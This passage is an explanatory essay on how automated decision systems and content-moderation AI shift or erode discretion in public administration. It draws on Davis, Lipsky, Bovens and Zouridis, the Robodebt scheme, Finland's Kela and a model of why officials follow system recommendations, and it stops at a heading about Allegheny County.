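# How content-moderation AI and automated decision systems erode professional judgement in public institutions

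## What is professional judgement in a public institution, and why might automation erode it?

Professional judgement in a public institution is the trained use of discretion in a particular case, for reasons the decision-maker can give and defend. Caseworkers use it to decide whether a family qualifies for help, and judges use it to set sentences. For decades public bodies have passed parts of this work to software, which now scores people for risk, sorts applications, drafts documents and screens text and images for rule violations. Critics argue that the software erodes professional judgement. Defenders reply that officials often judged badly, and that software can be quicker and more consistent. Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of terms such as "discretion" and "accountability", which scholars of law and public administration defined with some care before most of these systems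 existed.

### Discretion, and what officials do with it

A benefits officer might receive a renewal form eleven days after the claimant's thirty-day deadline. Under the regulation, the office must stop payment when a form is late "without good cause". The claimant writes that she was in hospital. The regulation allows the officer to accept this explanation, ask for a discharge letter or stop the payment.

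In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, defined an official as having discretion whenever the effective limits on his power leave him free to choose among courses of action, including doing nothing. Under this definition, an officer whose manual forbids accepting late forms still has discretion if no supervisor ever checks, because the rule does not effectively limit him.

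Professional judgement is the reasoned use of discretion. An official deciding whether to excuse a claimant's missed deadline compares the hospital dates with the deadline, checks whether the claimant has been late before, and writes down a reason that she could repeat to a tribunal. Deciding by mood would also be a use of discretion, but it would not be professional. Reiss (1970), in *Culp: Discretionary Justice*, a review of Davis's book, treated discretionary judgement as the core of any profession, ordinarily open to review only by the professional's peers. He pointed out that bureaucracies rest on nearly the opposite idea, that officials apply rules and choose as little as possible. Hospitals and schools have to combine both ideas, which may be why professionals so often find them hard to work in.

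A clerk who handles late forms exercises judgement, even though she may have no claim to professional status. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. He found discretion even among clerks in welfare and housing offices, who on paper are tightly constrained by rules and supervisors. The rules themselves made supervision harder, because in most welfare departments they were encyclopedic in length and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones. Lipsky concluded that these workers make policy as well as carry it out, because their individual decisions add up to what the agency does.

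### Why legislators leave room, and why they limit it

Some official acts involve no choice. In 1984, a California appeal court called an act "ministerial" when the officer must perform it in a prescribed way, whatever he thinks of it (the case is excerpted in Alexi's *What is considered discretion when it comes to discretion?*). Legislators could make the decision on the late form ministerial by barring payment after day thirty, without exception.

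The teaching text *Preface: Discretion* explains that lawmakers often leave decisions to officials' discretion because they write laws without all the facts and conditions later change. Lipsky found further reasons in the officials' work, much of which is too complicated for a set of instructions. He doubted that police officers would go out on the street if they had to follow such instructions in a hostile encounter. The work also requires responding to the person, since the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Another reason he gave is that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

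Davis worried more about the damage discretion can do. He thought the greatest injustice occurred where rules give little guidance, because an official's emotions or a political favour can then tip the decision. He proposed abolishing unnecessary discretion and confining, structuring and checking the rest to an optimal degree rather than as much as possible. In Reiss's summary, rules confine discretion, openness structures it, and supervision and review check it. For the late form, this could mean a list of what counts as good cause, a letter giving the claimant the reason for the decision, and a right of appeal.

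Two of Lipsky's cases show how much the value of discretion depends on who uses it. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its estates, adopted a rule that applicants would be offered places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to protect their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites, evaded the rule. They coached favoured applicants in how to qualify as emergencies, and other people's files went missing. In the second case, Veterans Administration hospitals could not treat outpatients unless they expected to admit them. When doctors thought a patient needed treatment but not a bed, they apparently listed him as a coming admission anyway. After the administration allowed outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months. Software that enforced these rules would have stopped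 both the Boston staff and the doctors.

Accountability is the usual safeguard against the first sort of conduct. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the definition most later writers use. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a manager. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. All of these conditions must be met. An officer who sends the claimant a standard paragraph has explained something, but she is not accountable in this sense if nobody can question her about it or reverse the decision.

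### What the software does

In 1980, Lipsky listed further automation among the choices facing public services, and he thought society was not ready to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". The automated systems introduced since then fall into four kinds.

The oldest kind of automated decision system puts fixed rules into code. For example, a program compares the date on a form with the deadline and always gives the same answer for the same date. Davis, whom Reiss quotes, admired the US Social Security Administration for working this way in the 1960s. Computers did most of the work on old-age claims, and only a tiny proportion of claims ended in dispute.

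To produce a predictive score, developers fit a statistical model to the records of earlier claimants. The model then turns a new claimant's details into a number, such as the estimated chance that her claim is false. The hospital stay affects the number only if it is among the details on record.

A classifier assigns an item to a category, usually with a score, and the system acts or alerts a person when the score passes a threshold. Content-moderation AI uses classifiers to label text, images or video as breaking a rule, and then removes the item or sends it to a person. A benefits office could use a classifier to find threats against staff in incoming letters.

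Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce new text. Such a model could summarise the claimant's file or draft the letter refusing her claim. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal said in September 2023 that he had used a generative tool to help draft judicial opinions (Avery, 2026).

Any of these can prepare, recommend or make a decision. Software prepares a decision when it gathers or drafts material and a person decides, as with Birss. It recommends one when "stop payment" appears on the officer's screen and she can confirm it or depart from it. A departure is called an override. Software makes the decision when the payment stops overnight and the letter goes out without anyone checking. Automated decision systems are systems that do any of these three things.

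A system's official level of automation can understate its influence on decisions. An officer who has four minutes for each case and must justify every override in writing may confirm whatever the system recommends, which in practice makes the recommendation the decision. A system that only summarises cases can also determine the outcome. If the summary leaves out a hospital stay, the officer may never learn that there was anything to judge.

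### Three losses under one name

"Erosion" usually covers several losses at once. The officer loses authority if the system stops the payment and she has no power to restart it, even if she knows what counts as good cause. She loses skill if, after years of confirming recommendations, she can no longer weigh the hospital letter unaided. If she joined after the system arrived, she may never have learned how. In either case, she may still have the authority to override the system. The claimant loses anyone who answers for the decision if the officer blames the system and the agency blames the supplier, which can happen even when the staff are skilled.

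Each loss needs its own evidence. How often staff override the system is evidence about their authority, but it shows little about their skill, which researchers can test only by watching staff work without the system. To assess answerability, researchers need to find out whether a claimant who asks why a decision was made can reach someone with the power to change it.

### "How AI Destroys Institutions"

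*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) makes the most sweeping version of this argument, that AI systems degrade civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press, and are likely to destroy them. The UC Law Journal published the essay, by two law professors at Boston University, in 2026. It uses "AI" to mean generative systems, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated decision systems such as content moderation. It uses "institution" to mean the body of norms in a field like medicine, not the hospital where people practise it.

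Hartzog and Silbey write that AI does harm "when used according to its design", so better behaviour by its owners would not remove the harm. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, his introduction to an interview with the pair, Hendrix (2026) also stresses that, on their account, the erosion happens in most instances while the systems work as intended. The reasoning rests on "affordances", the properties of an object that suggest how to use it, as a coffee mug suggests lifting.

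Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise, because people are inclined to hand over skilled work to software that looks accurate. When its output is right, staff get less practice, and know-how that would have passed from one employee to the next is lost. When it is wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistake. Hartzog and Silbey count both outcomes as damage, which makes this part of the argument difficult to test, since no error rate, high or low, would count as evidence against it. Their main evidence for the loss of skill is a survey in which knowledge workers reported their own effort while using generative AI, which does not measure what caseworkers can do.

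They also argue that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the points at which people reflect and object. When a filter selects which medical bills an insurer will cover, the patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. Somebody chose the rule, but the people who deal with its results can't see or challenge it. They imagine a taxpayer who learns that he owes $100,000 because a new system at the tax office found the debt, though no official knows quite how. They cite Stanislav Petrov, who disbelieved a Soviet warning system when it falsely reported American missiles, as the sort of dissenter an institution loses when software replaces him. In a footnote, they suggest more mildly that judgement may move upstream, for example from people with expertise in healthcare to people with expertise in coding. Scholars of public administration call the end point of that move "system-level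 bureaucracy".

The last effect is isolation, as colleagues deal with software instead of one another. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it, in which 54 per cent of recipients came to see their colleagues as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. Isolation could contribute to the loss of skill, because new officers learn a good deal by asking experienced ones, though it is not itself a loss of authority, skill or answerability.

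Hartzog and Silbey quote an opposing view from Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who hold that AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent, and even more legitimate, if clear human lines of accountability remain, staff can verify that the system works, and agencies keep it out of places where it would do harm. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards get watered down wherever people face strong incentives to make money or finish quickly. This is plausible, but it is in tension with their claim about design. If incentives weaken the safeguards, then managers and budgets cause a good part of the harm, and a different manager might get a different result from the same software. Hartzog and Silbey's claim that even the best deployments do substantial harm is the one that most needs evidence.

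In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises the essay warmly but wants the word "Generative" added to its title, because he thinks its argument applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. If he is right, the essay's implications for a moderation classifier or a fraud score are less certain.

### "Relative to what?"

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In the abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, he writes that they "never quite say" what they are comparing AI with. He suspects that they are comparing it with institutions as they ought to work, such as courts that guarantee accountability and universities devoted to free inquiry. The risks may look smaller when AI is compared with institutions as they are, and some uses of AI may help. For example, a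 person who cannot afford a lawyer could get imperfect help from a machine instead of no help.

Hartzog and Silbey concede part of this. They write that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", and that removing AI would not necessarily mend them. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thought Perlman's question skilful but somewhat beside the point. He read Perlman as asking for an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, and Hartzog and Silbey as urging precaution against a catastrophe that nobody could reverse. Horwitz also suspected that the decay came first, and that AI is an accelerant on a house already on fire. (He mentions, too, that Perlman disclosed Claude's help in drafting the reply, which has no bearing on whether the question is a good one.)

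Precaution may be a reasonable policy, but showing that erosion has happened requires a baseline. Perlman's question about generative AI applies equally to a risk score. The careful officer who checks the hospital dates is one possible baseline for the benefits office. Lipsky described a less comfortable one, in which staff with huge caseloads have to process people in bulk and, at worst, fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Managers had also been tightening their control for years. Long before language models were in use, *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK* (2006) examined how far Lipsky's account still fitted British professionals after some twenty-five years of reform.

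In 1970, Reiss criticised Davis for a similar lack of evidence. Davis wanted officials to have less discretion, but he offered no before-and-after studies showing that agencies treated people more justly after reducing it. Hartzog and Silbey need the same kind of evidence for the opposite claim. In the benefits office, that would mean comparing what happened to late forms before and after the software arrived, with similar staffing and budgets.

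## How does discretion pass from caseworkers to the designers of a system?

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how the Dutch student grants office changed over some thirty years, until its staff hardly decided individual cases at all. Before computers arrived, officials knew most of their applicants, because the group changed little from year to year, and they sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. When a shopkeeper kept no proper accounts, an official estimated what he could afford to pay towards his child's studies. The office also gave girls less than boys, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes, and one head of department, after seeing a student arrive by car, decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

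### From the street to the system

Bovens and Zouridis call the old grants office a street-level bureaucracy, a term they take from Lipsky. At this stage, the caseworker holds the discretion. A superior signs the decision, and a court may review it. The computer, if the office has one, only stores records and prints letters.

The grants office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s for tasks such as printing letters. Bovens and Zouridis noticed that automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. A letter template needs a fixed list of possible decisions, and each decision then needs a fixed method for reaching it. Once the method is fixed, the office knows which facts it needs and can collect them on a standard form. By the early 1980s, officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept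 it.

A new Student Finance Act confirmed the change to a screen-level bureaucracy in 1986 by setting out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers who had allocated grants. A student's case reached a person only if the student lodged a formal objection. According to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), staff kept some discretion in how they read a form and typed it in, which included adjusting the entries to get the result they wanted.

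In a system-level bureaucracy, caseworkers no longer enter the data either. After a reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own details and the computer took income data from the tax authorities. The remaining staff built and maintained systems, answered questions or dealt with objections. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion now belongs to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who choose what a vague term will mean and which databases to connect. They had to turn the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, for instance, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. When a designer misreads such a rule, the mistake affects every student it covers, rather than the one student whose grant a caseworker would have got wrong.

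The same shift happened with Dutch speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each take the circumstances into account, and a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing might pay less. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. The law no longer lets anyone reduce it for a missing sign.

In both cases, parliament also rewrote the law, so the software alone did not displace the officials. Bovens and Zouridis expected the change mainly in large, centralised agencies whose laws have an "if this, then that" structure, and only where managers who want efficiency back the lawyers and system designers. They made no claim about teaching, nursing or policing. They also saw benefits, since an expert system's decision can't depend on whether an official looked out of the window and saw the applicant arrive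 by car.

In 2014, the computer at the Dutch Social Insurance Bank made 77 per cent of decisions on child benefit. By the time of the 2020 study, the tax administration's computer decided about 90 per cent of 11 million annual returns. Zouridis and colleagues also found that a newer group had wide discretion, the data analysts who search the records for patterns and suggest which cases should be checked. Ministers and senior managers keep their formal authority, since they must approve what analysts and engineers propose, but it may be hard to exercise. In both agencies the software had grown by additions over many years, and even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of it.

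### Five choices that decide cases in advance

Suppose the benefits office with the late renewal form orders software to handle late forms, and the regulation still excuses lateness for "good cause". The software's designers then decide how it applies that exception.

The designers have to decide which facts get a field. If the online form offers only "illness", "bereavement" and "postal delay", a claimant whose house flooded has nowhere to say so. A paper form has boxes too, but a claimant can write in the margin and an officer can read the note.

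The designers also have to turn "good cause" into a variable, such as a hospital stay of at least three nights during the thirty days. The new test is clear and applies equally to everyone, but it excludes a claimant who spent two nights in hospital and the next fortnight in bed, whom an officer might well have excused. The office now applies a narrower rule even though the regulation has not changed.

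Designers also decide what the program does by default if the hospital's records do not arrive. It can keep paying, stop the payment or hold the case for an officer. This choice determines who bears the burden of proof, and it can matter more than any other when few people reply to letters.

If the software scores claims, someone sets the threshold at which payment stops, much as someone does for a content filter. A lower threshold catches more false claims but also stops payment on more honest ones, and a manager may choose the threshold simply to match the number of cases the staff can handle.

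The last choice is which cases reach a person. Officials at the Social Insurance Bank handled child benefit cases that were flagged for fraud or had an international aspect on which the database lacked information. However much discretion they may have had in those cases, they had none in the other 77 per cent, which they never saw. An unusual case will not reach them if it looks ordinary because the form has no field for the unusual fact.

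Even when an official steps in, the correction may not fully undo the original decision. Zouridis and colleagues found that the Dutch systems had trouble applying decisions retroactively. If an agency withdrew a decision that the system had stored as a code, nobody could delete the code, and staff could only attach a note saying it was wrong. Other agencies used the same data for their own decisions.

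### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the effect a default can have. The government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people whose declared income did not match their tax records. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 in several versions, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes reported on it in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

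The Department of Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If the two could not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income over a period, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched her actual earnings.

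Under Robodebt, caseworkers no longer read the file, spoke to the recipient or asked the employer for information. Instead, the recipient got a letter telling her to go online and explain the mismatch. If she did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed online that the total her employer had reported was correct, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given. Employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Nobody warned her that confirming the total would lead to this averaging. Wherever the averaged figure exceeded what she could earn on full benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back, with a 10 per cent penalty.

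Australian law bases benefit on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next thirteen on benefit, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that financial year. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Period | Real earnings per fortnight | Earnings she declared | Averaged earnings |
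|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnights 1–13, in work | A$2,000 | none required, no benefit claimed | A$1,000 |
| Fortnights 14–26, on benefit | A$0 | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The total for the year is right, but the figure for every fortnight is wrong. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 in the second half of the year, and the error in the first half doesn't offset this because she claimed no benefit then. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, each fortnight on benefit produces a false overpayment of A$450. Over thirteen fortnights that comes to A$5,850, and the penalty raises the demand to A$6,435. If the employer had given the dates she worked, averaging would have put A$2,000 in the right fortnights and she would have owed nothing.

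Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that people who do not work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The department had reason to expect that the default would decide most cases. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The alleged debts could be five years old, so some letters went to old addresses. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The staff who set up the system deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online version, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging.

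Automation was only partly to blame. The 2015 version of the scheme used staff instead of the online system, and it too relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. The rule would have been unlawful whoever applied it. The software let the department send out 20,000 letters a week from September 2016, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The government expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Commission found that keeping staff out of most cases was critical to the predicted savings.

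The elected government did not knowingly choose averaging either when Cabinet approved the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute sent to two ministers in February 2015 said that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet the next month left out averaging and falsely stated that how the government assessed income would not change. Robodebt's designers built a system that could apply an unlawful rule as consistently as a lawful one, although Bovens and Zouridis had thought that system-level bureaucracies would carry out the law almost perfectly.

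### The staff who objected

Frontline officers saw the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, recalls in the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt* that a manager briefed her team on the averaging plan in 2015. The team could not see how it would work, she says, because they had always tried to avoid averaging over the whole period an employer gave.

In early 2016, Taylor wrote to her supervisor and to an internal help desk. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, she told them that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" and called this a fraudulent act. She was exercising professional judgement but had no power over the design. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017, after no one had acted on her warnings.

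In late submissions, other staff told the Commission that they and their managers had known the debts were illegal. Johnson (2023), a journalist, reports that these staff stayed anonymous because they feared repercussions. Their accounts are hard to check individually, but a later inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission described a workplace in which they are believable. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reports that the inquiry found senior leaders were intimidating and people often took criticism as an attempt to delay government policy. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that the inquiry concluded twelve current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times.

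Outside the department, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those people's debts from other evidence but kept averaging everyone else's income. It changed course only after two recipients took it to the Federal Court in 2019 and the Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged data alone could not establish a debt. In November, the government stopped raising debts on that basis. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

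The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred. It found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was in preparation, and another by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because too little of its evidence would be admissible in a criminal court.

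The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that the benefits agency consult frontline staff while designing new programmes, and publish its business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Both measures would let people other than the designers judge the design. Had they been in place, they might have stopped the averaging rule before the first letter went out.

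### Does technology always narrow discretion?

Several scholars think the three-stage account understates caseworkers' power. In 2004, Tony Evans and John Harris drew on British social work to argue that more rules do not automatically mean more control, and may even create discretion, because someone has to interpret the rules and choose between them when they conflict. Software can be seen as another layer of rules, and the Dutch form processors who adjusted their entries had found some discretion within it.

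*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) uses Aurélien Buffat's 2015 terms for the two sides of the debate over automation and discretion. The "curtailment" side, which includes Bovens and Zouridis, holds that automation removes the need for an official's judgement. The "enablement" side argues that better information helps officials judge well, and that frontline work is too complex for a system to capture in full. Goldsmith and Yang think that AI moves discretion between levels of an organisation. It may take over routine decisions while giving officials more time and better data for complicated ones.

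One of Goldsmith and Yang's examples is SALER, a program that looks for financial irregularities in public purchasing for the regional government of Valencia in Spain. Civil servants treat an alert as a starting point and may dismiss it, whereas under Robodebt an unanswered letter led to a debt. However, Goldsmith and Yang chose their examples to illustrate tools that support discretion, so the examples cannot show how common such tools are. Alerts also direct officials' attention, and officials may never look closely at a purchase that doesn't trigger one. Being free to dismiss an alert also doesn't mean that officials do so in practice.

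Jorna and Wagenaar raised a different objection in 2007, after studying two Dutch cases. According to Zouridis and colleagues, they found that operational staff kept their freedom to interpret and choose, but that the computer system had hidden it. Goldsmith and Yang add that in the allocation of subsidies, the system recorded what staff had decided but not how much discretion they had used. If this is common, anyone who measures discretion from an agency's electronic records will underestimate it. Staff discretion does not help claimants whose cases no member of staff opens, however, and the Dutch child benefit and tax systems have a great many such cases.

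The two sides are partly describing different kinds of work. Goldsmith and Yang find broad agreement in the research that the effect depends on the task, with routine work losing discretion and complex work sometimes gaining it. Last-resort welfare is hard to classify as either, because an agency has to process it in bulk while the law requires an individual assessment. *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* (Tuomola and Saikkonen, 2026) examines one such benefit, Finland's basic social assistance, which moved from municipal welfare offices to Kela, the national insurance institution, in 2017. By 2022, about 80 per cent of applications arrived online. Kela is a screen-level bureaucracy, because software calculates the amount and a benefits officer checks the applicant's information by hand.

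Tuomola and Saikkonen studied benefit cuts for recipients who refuse work without a valid reason. Until February 2026, the law allowed Kela to cut the benefit by up to 20 per cent, or up to 40 per cent for repeated refusals, as long as the cut did not endanger a dignified life and was not otherwise unreasonable. Legislators meant officers to choose smaller cuts when the person's situation called for them, but Kela applied the cuts as flat rates.

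Tuomola and Saikkonen compared six versions of Kela's guidelines from 2017 to 2023 to see how the agency steered these decisions. They separated binding instructions ("must be informed") from looser ones ("if needed") and noted where the text told officers to use discretion. Because the relevant law had hardly changed, they interpreted the revisions as Kela's repeated attempts to find wording that would produce individual assessments in a system designed for mass processing. The guidelines grew from 163 pages to 223, and Kela updated them 288 times between taking over the benefit and July 2025. Tuomola and Saikkonen conclude that trying to preserve discretion in such a system may weaken both individual assessment and accountability.

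Davis defines discretion by the effective limits on an official's power, and by that definition a Kela officer may have had little discretion over the size of a cut. The law allowed 5 per cent and the guidelines referred to discretion, yet the usual result was the full rate. Tuomola and Saikkonen studied documents and did not watch officers decide, so they cannot say whether the software, the guidelines, the workload or a lack of training in social work contributed most to the flat rates.

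## Why do officials who keep the final say follow the system?

An official with the power to override a system may still confirm nearly everything it recommends, much as Kela's officers usually applied the full benefit cut. She may trust the system more than she should. She may also suspect that it is wrong but go along with it because only disagreeing has a downside for her.

### What makes an officer confirm

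Suppose the system recommends that a benefits officer stop a claimant's payments because the renewal form was late, and the claimant's note about the hospital is somewhere in the file.

Automation bias would lead the officer to follow the recommendation even though the note shows that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, she acts on a wrong recommendation despite the evidence against it. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as she might if the screen recommended paying a false claim. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems, where a person could in principle find out the relevant fact. The hospital stay is such a fact. For forecasts, such as whether a defendant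 will turn up in court, researchers have more often discussed "algorithm aversion", a tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Findings from cockpits may therefore be a poor guide to how officials treat risk scores.

Lack of time can also lead to the same decision. A hurried officer may never open the note, although she would have excused the claimant if she had read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on such tools.

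Officials may also have to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The UK Home Office reportedly has such a rule for IPIC, a tool that recommends immigration cases for officials to act on. The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, required a supervisor's approval before staff could dismiss certain calls that its software had scored as high-risk. These rules have a respectable purpose, and Davis might have welcomed them as a check on arbitrary decisions, but they make disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing with it.

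The officer can also face more blame for overruling the system than for following it. If she keeps paying a claim that turns out to be false, the record shows that she overruled the system. If she wrongly stops a payment, she has followed the recommendation, and nobody may notice the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

Performance targets also discourage overrides. While the officer spends a quarter of an hour on the phone to the hospital, they close no other cases, and a manager who counts closed cases will see only the delay. Some managers may also want staff to defer to the system. Robodebt's predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases, and an agency that has promised such savings has little reason to make overrides easy.

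### A model of the choice

A simple model, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, illustrates how these pressures combine. In it, *p* is the officer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. *V* is what she gains by stopping a wrong recommendation, *B* is the blame she receives for a wrong override, and *c* is the burden of justifying an override, which she bears whether or not she turns out to be right. Confirming the recommendation has a value of zero.

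If she overrides, she gains *V* with probability *p*, loses *B* with probability 1 − *p*, and loses *c* in either case. Her expected gain is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*. She overrides when this is positive, which happens when *p* is greater than (*c* + *B*)/(*V* + *B*).

| Office | V | B | c | She overrides if she puts the chance of error above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes, nothing to justify | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
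| Equal stakes, written justification | 8 | 8 | 2 | 63% |
| Little credit for being right, nothing to justify | 4 | 8 | 0 | 67% |
| Little credit for being right, written justification | 4 | 8 | 2 | 83% |
| Little credit for being right, long justification | 4 | 8 | 5 | 108%, so never |

An officer who is 70 per cent sure that a recommendation is wrong would override it in the first office and confirm it in the fourth. If her estimates are sound, seven in ten of the recommendations she confirms at that level of doubt will be wrong. She may do this without any automation bias. In the last office, the burden of justifying an override outweighs what she gains by being right, so she confirms even when she is certain the recommendation is wrong.

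Blame, paperwork and targets all raise the threshold she has to reach before overriding the system. Automation bias and lack of time lower *p* instead, because an officer who trusts the screen too much, or never reads the note, does not suspect an error. An agency that trains its staff to spot errors therefore won't get many more overrides if the threshold stays at 83 per cent, and abolishing the written justification won't help an officer who hasn't had time to open the file.

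The model leaves out a lot. Few officials calculate this way, and many care about the claimant for her own sake, which would increase *V*. A tribunal or newspaper that blamed officers for following bad advice would also increase it. The blame also depends on the direction of the override. A child protection worker who investigates a family needlessly may expect less trouble than one who dismisses a call about a child who is later hurt, so she might override a low risk score more readily than a high one.

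### Deference in Poland and Spain

Staff at Polish job centres went along with a system they disliked. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, frontline staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer between 2014 and 2019, and software scored each entry from 0 to 8. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2 per cent of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. The rules made it difficult to change anyone's profile afterwards.

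The staff had little faith in the profiling. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decisions, 44 per cent of job centres said in an official evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent said the system should change. Automation bias is a poor explanation for why people follow a tool they think is useless, and the heavy burden of changing the profile is a better one.

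The rules appear looser in Spain. Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2010 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after release. Prison professionals make the final decision and can disagree with the algorithm, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluations match it in "the great majority of the cases". The Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, says that in most cases people seem to accept the algorithm's evaluation by default.

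Officials who agree with a system are not necessarily following it, though. A psychologist who has worked with a prisoner for two years may reach the same view as RisCanvi on her own. To find out how much the score influences psychologists, a researcher would have to record their judgements before they saw it, then see how often they changed them.

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will be attacked again. They have used it nationally since 2007, and AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish inmates not to be automatically monitored in fear of AI Act* reports its use in at least six million cases. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that human oversight of such systems is ineffective in practice. The study draws on laws, technical assessments and institutional documents, which are better evidence of what officers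 are allowed to do than of how they weigh a particular score.

### What a low override rate hides

Even an exact override rate would not show how much good the overrides do. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, and staff override it 50 times. The override rate is 5 per cent, but the benefit depends on how many of those 50 overrides correct errors and how many reverse correct decisions.

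| | All 50 overrides fall on errors | The 50 overrides fall at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations left standing | 50 | 95 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 50 | 140 |

In the first case, the staff halve the number of wrong decisions. In the second, they add 40 to the 100 that the system would have made alone. In a third office, the system might make only 50 mistakes and the staff catch every one. A manager who sees only the 5 per cent figure cannot tell these three offices apart.

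The rate also leaves out any influence staff have before the system produces its answer. One question in the Polish interview, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 set answers. A clerk who thought someone needed training could have chosen the answer that led to it, much as the Dutch form processors adjusted their entries, and no override would have been recorded.

A more useful measure compares how often staff override wrong recommendations with how often they override right ones. Agencies seldom know which recommendations were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County made the comparison possible.

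### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

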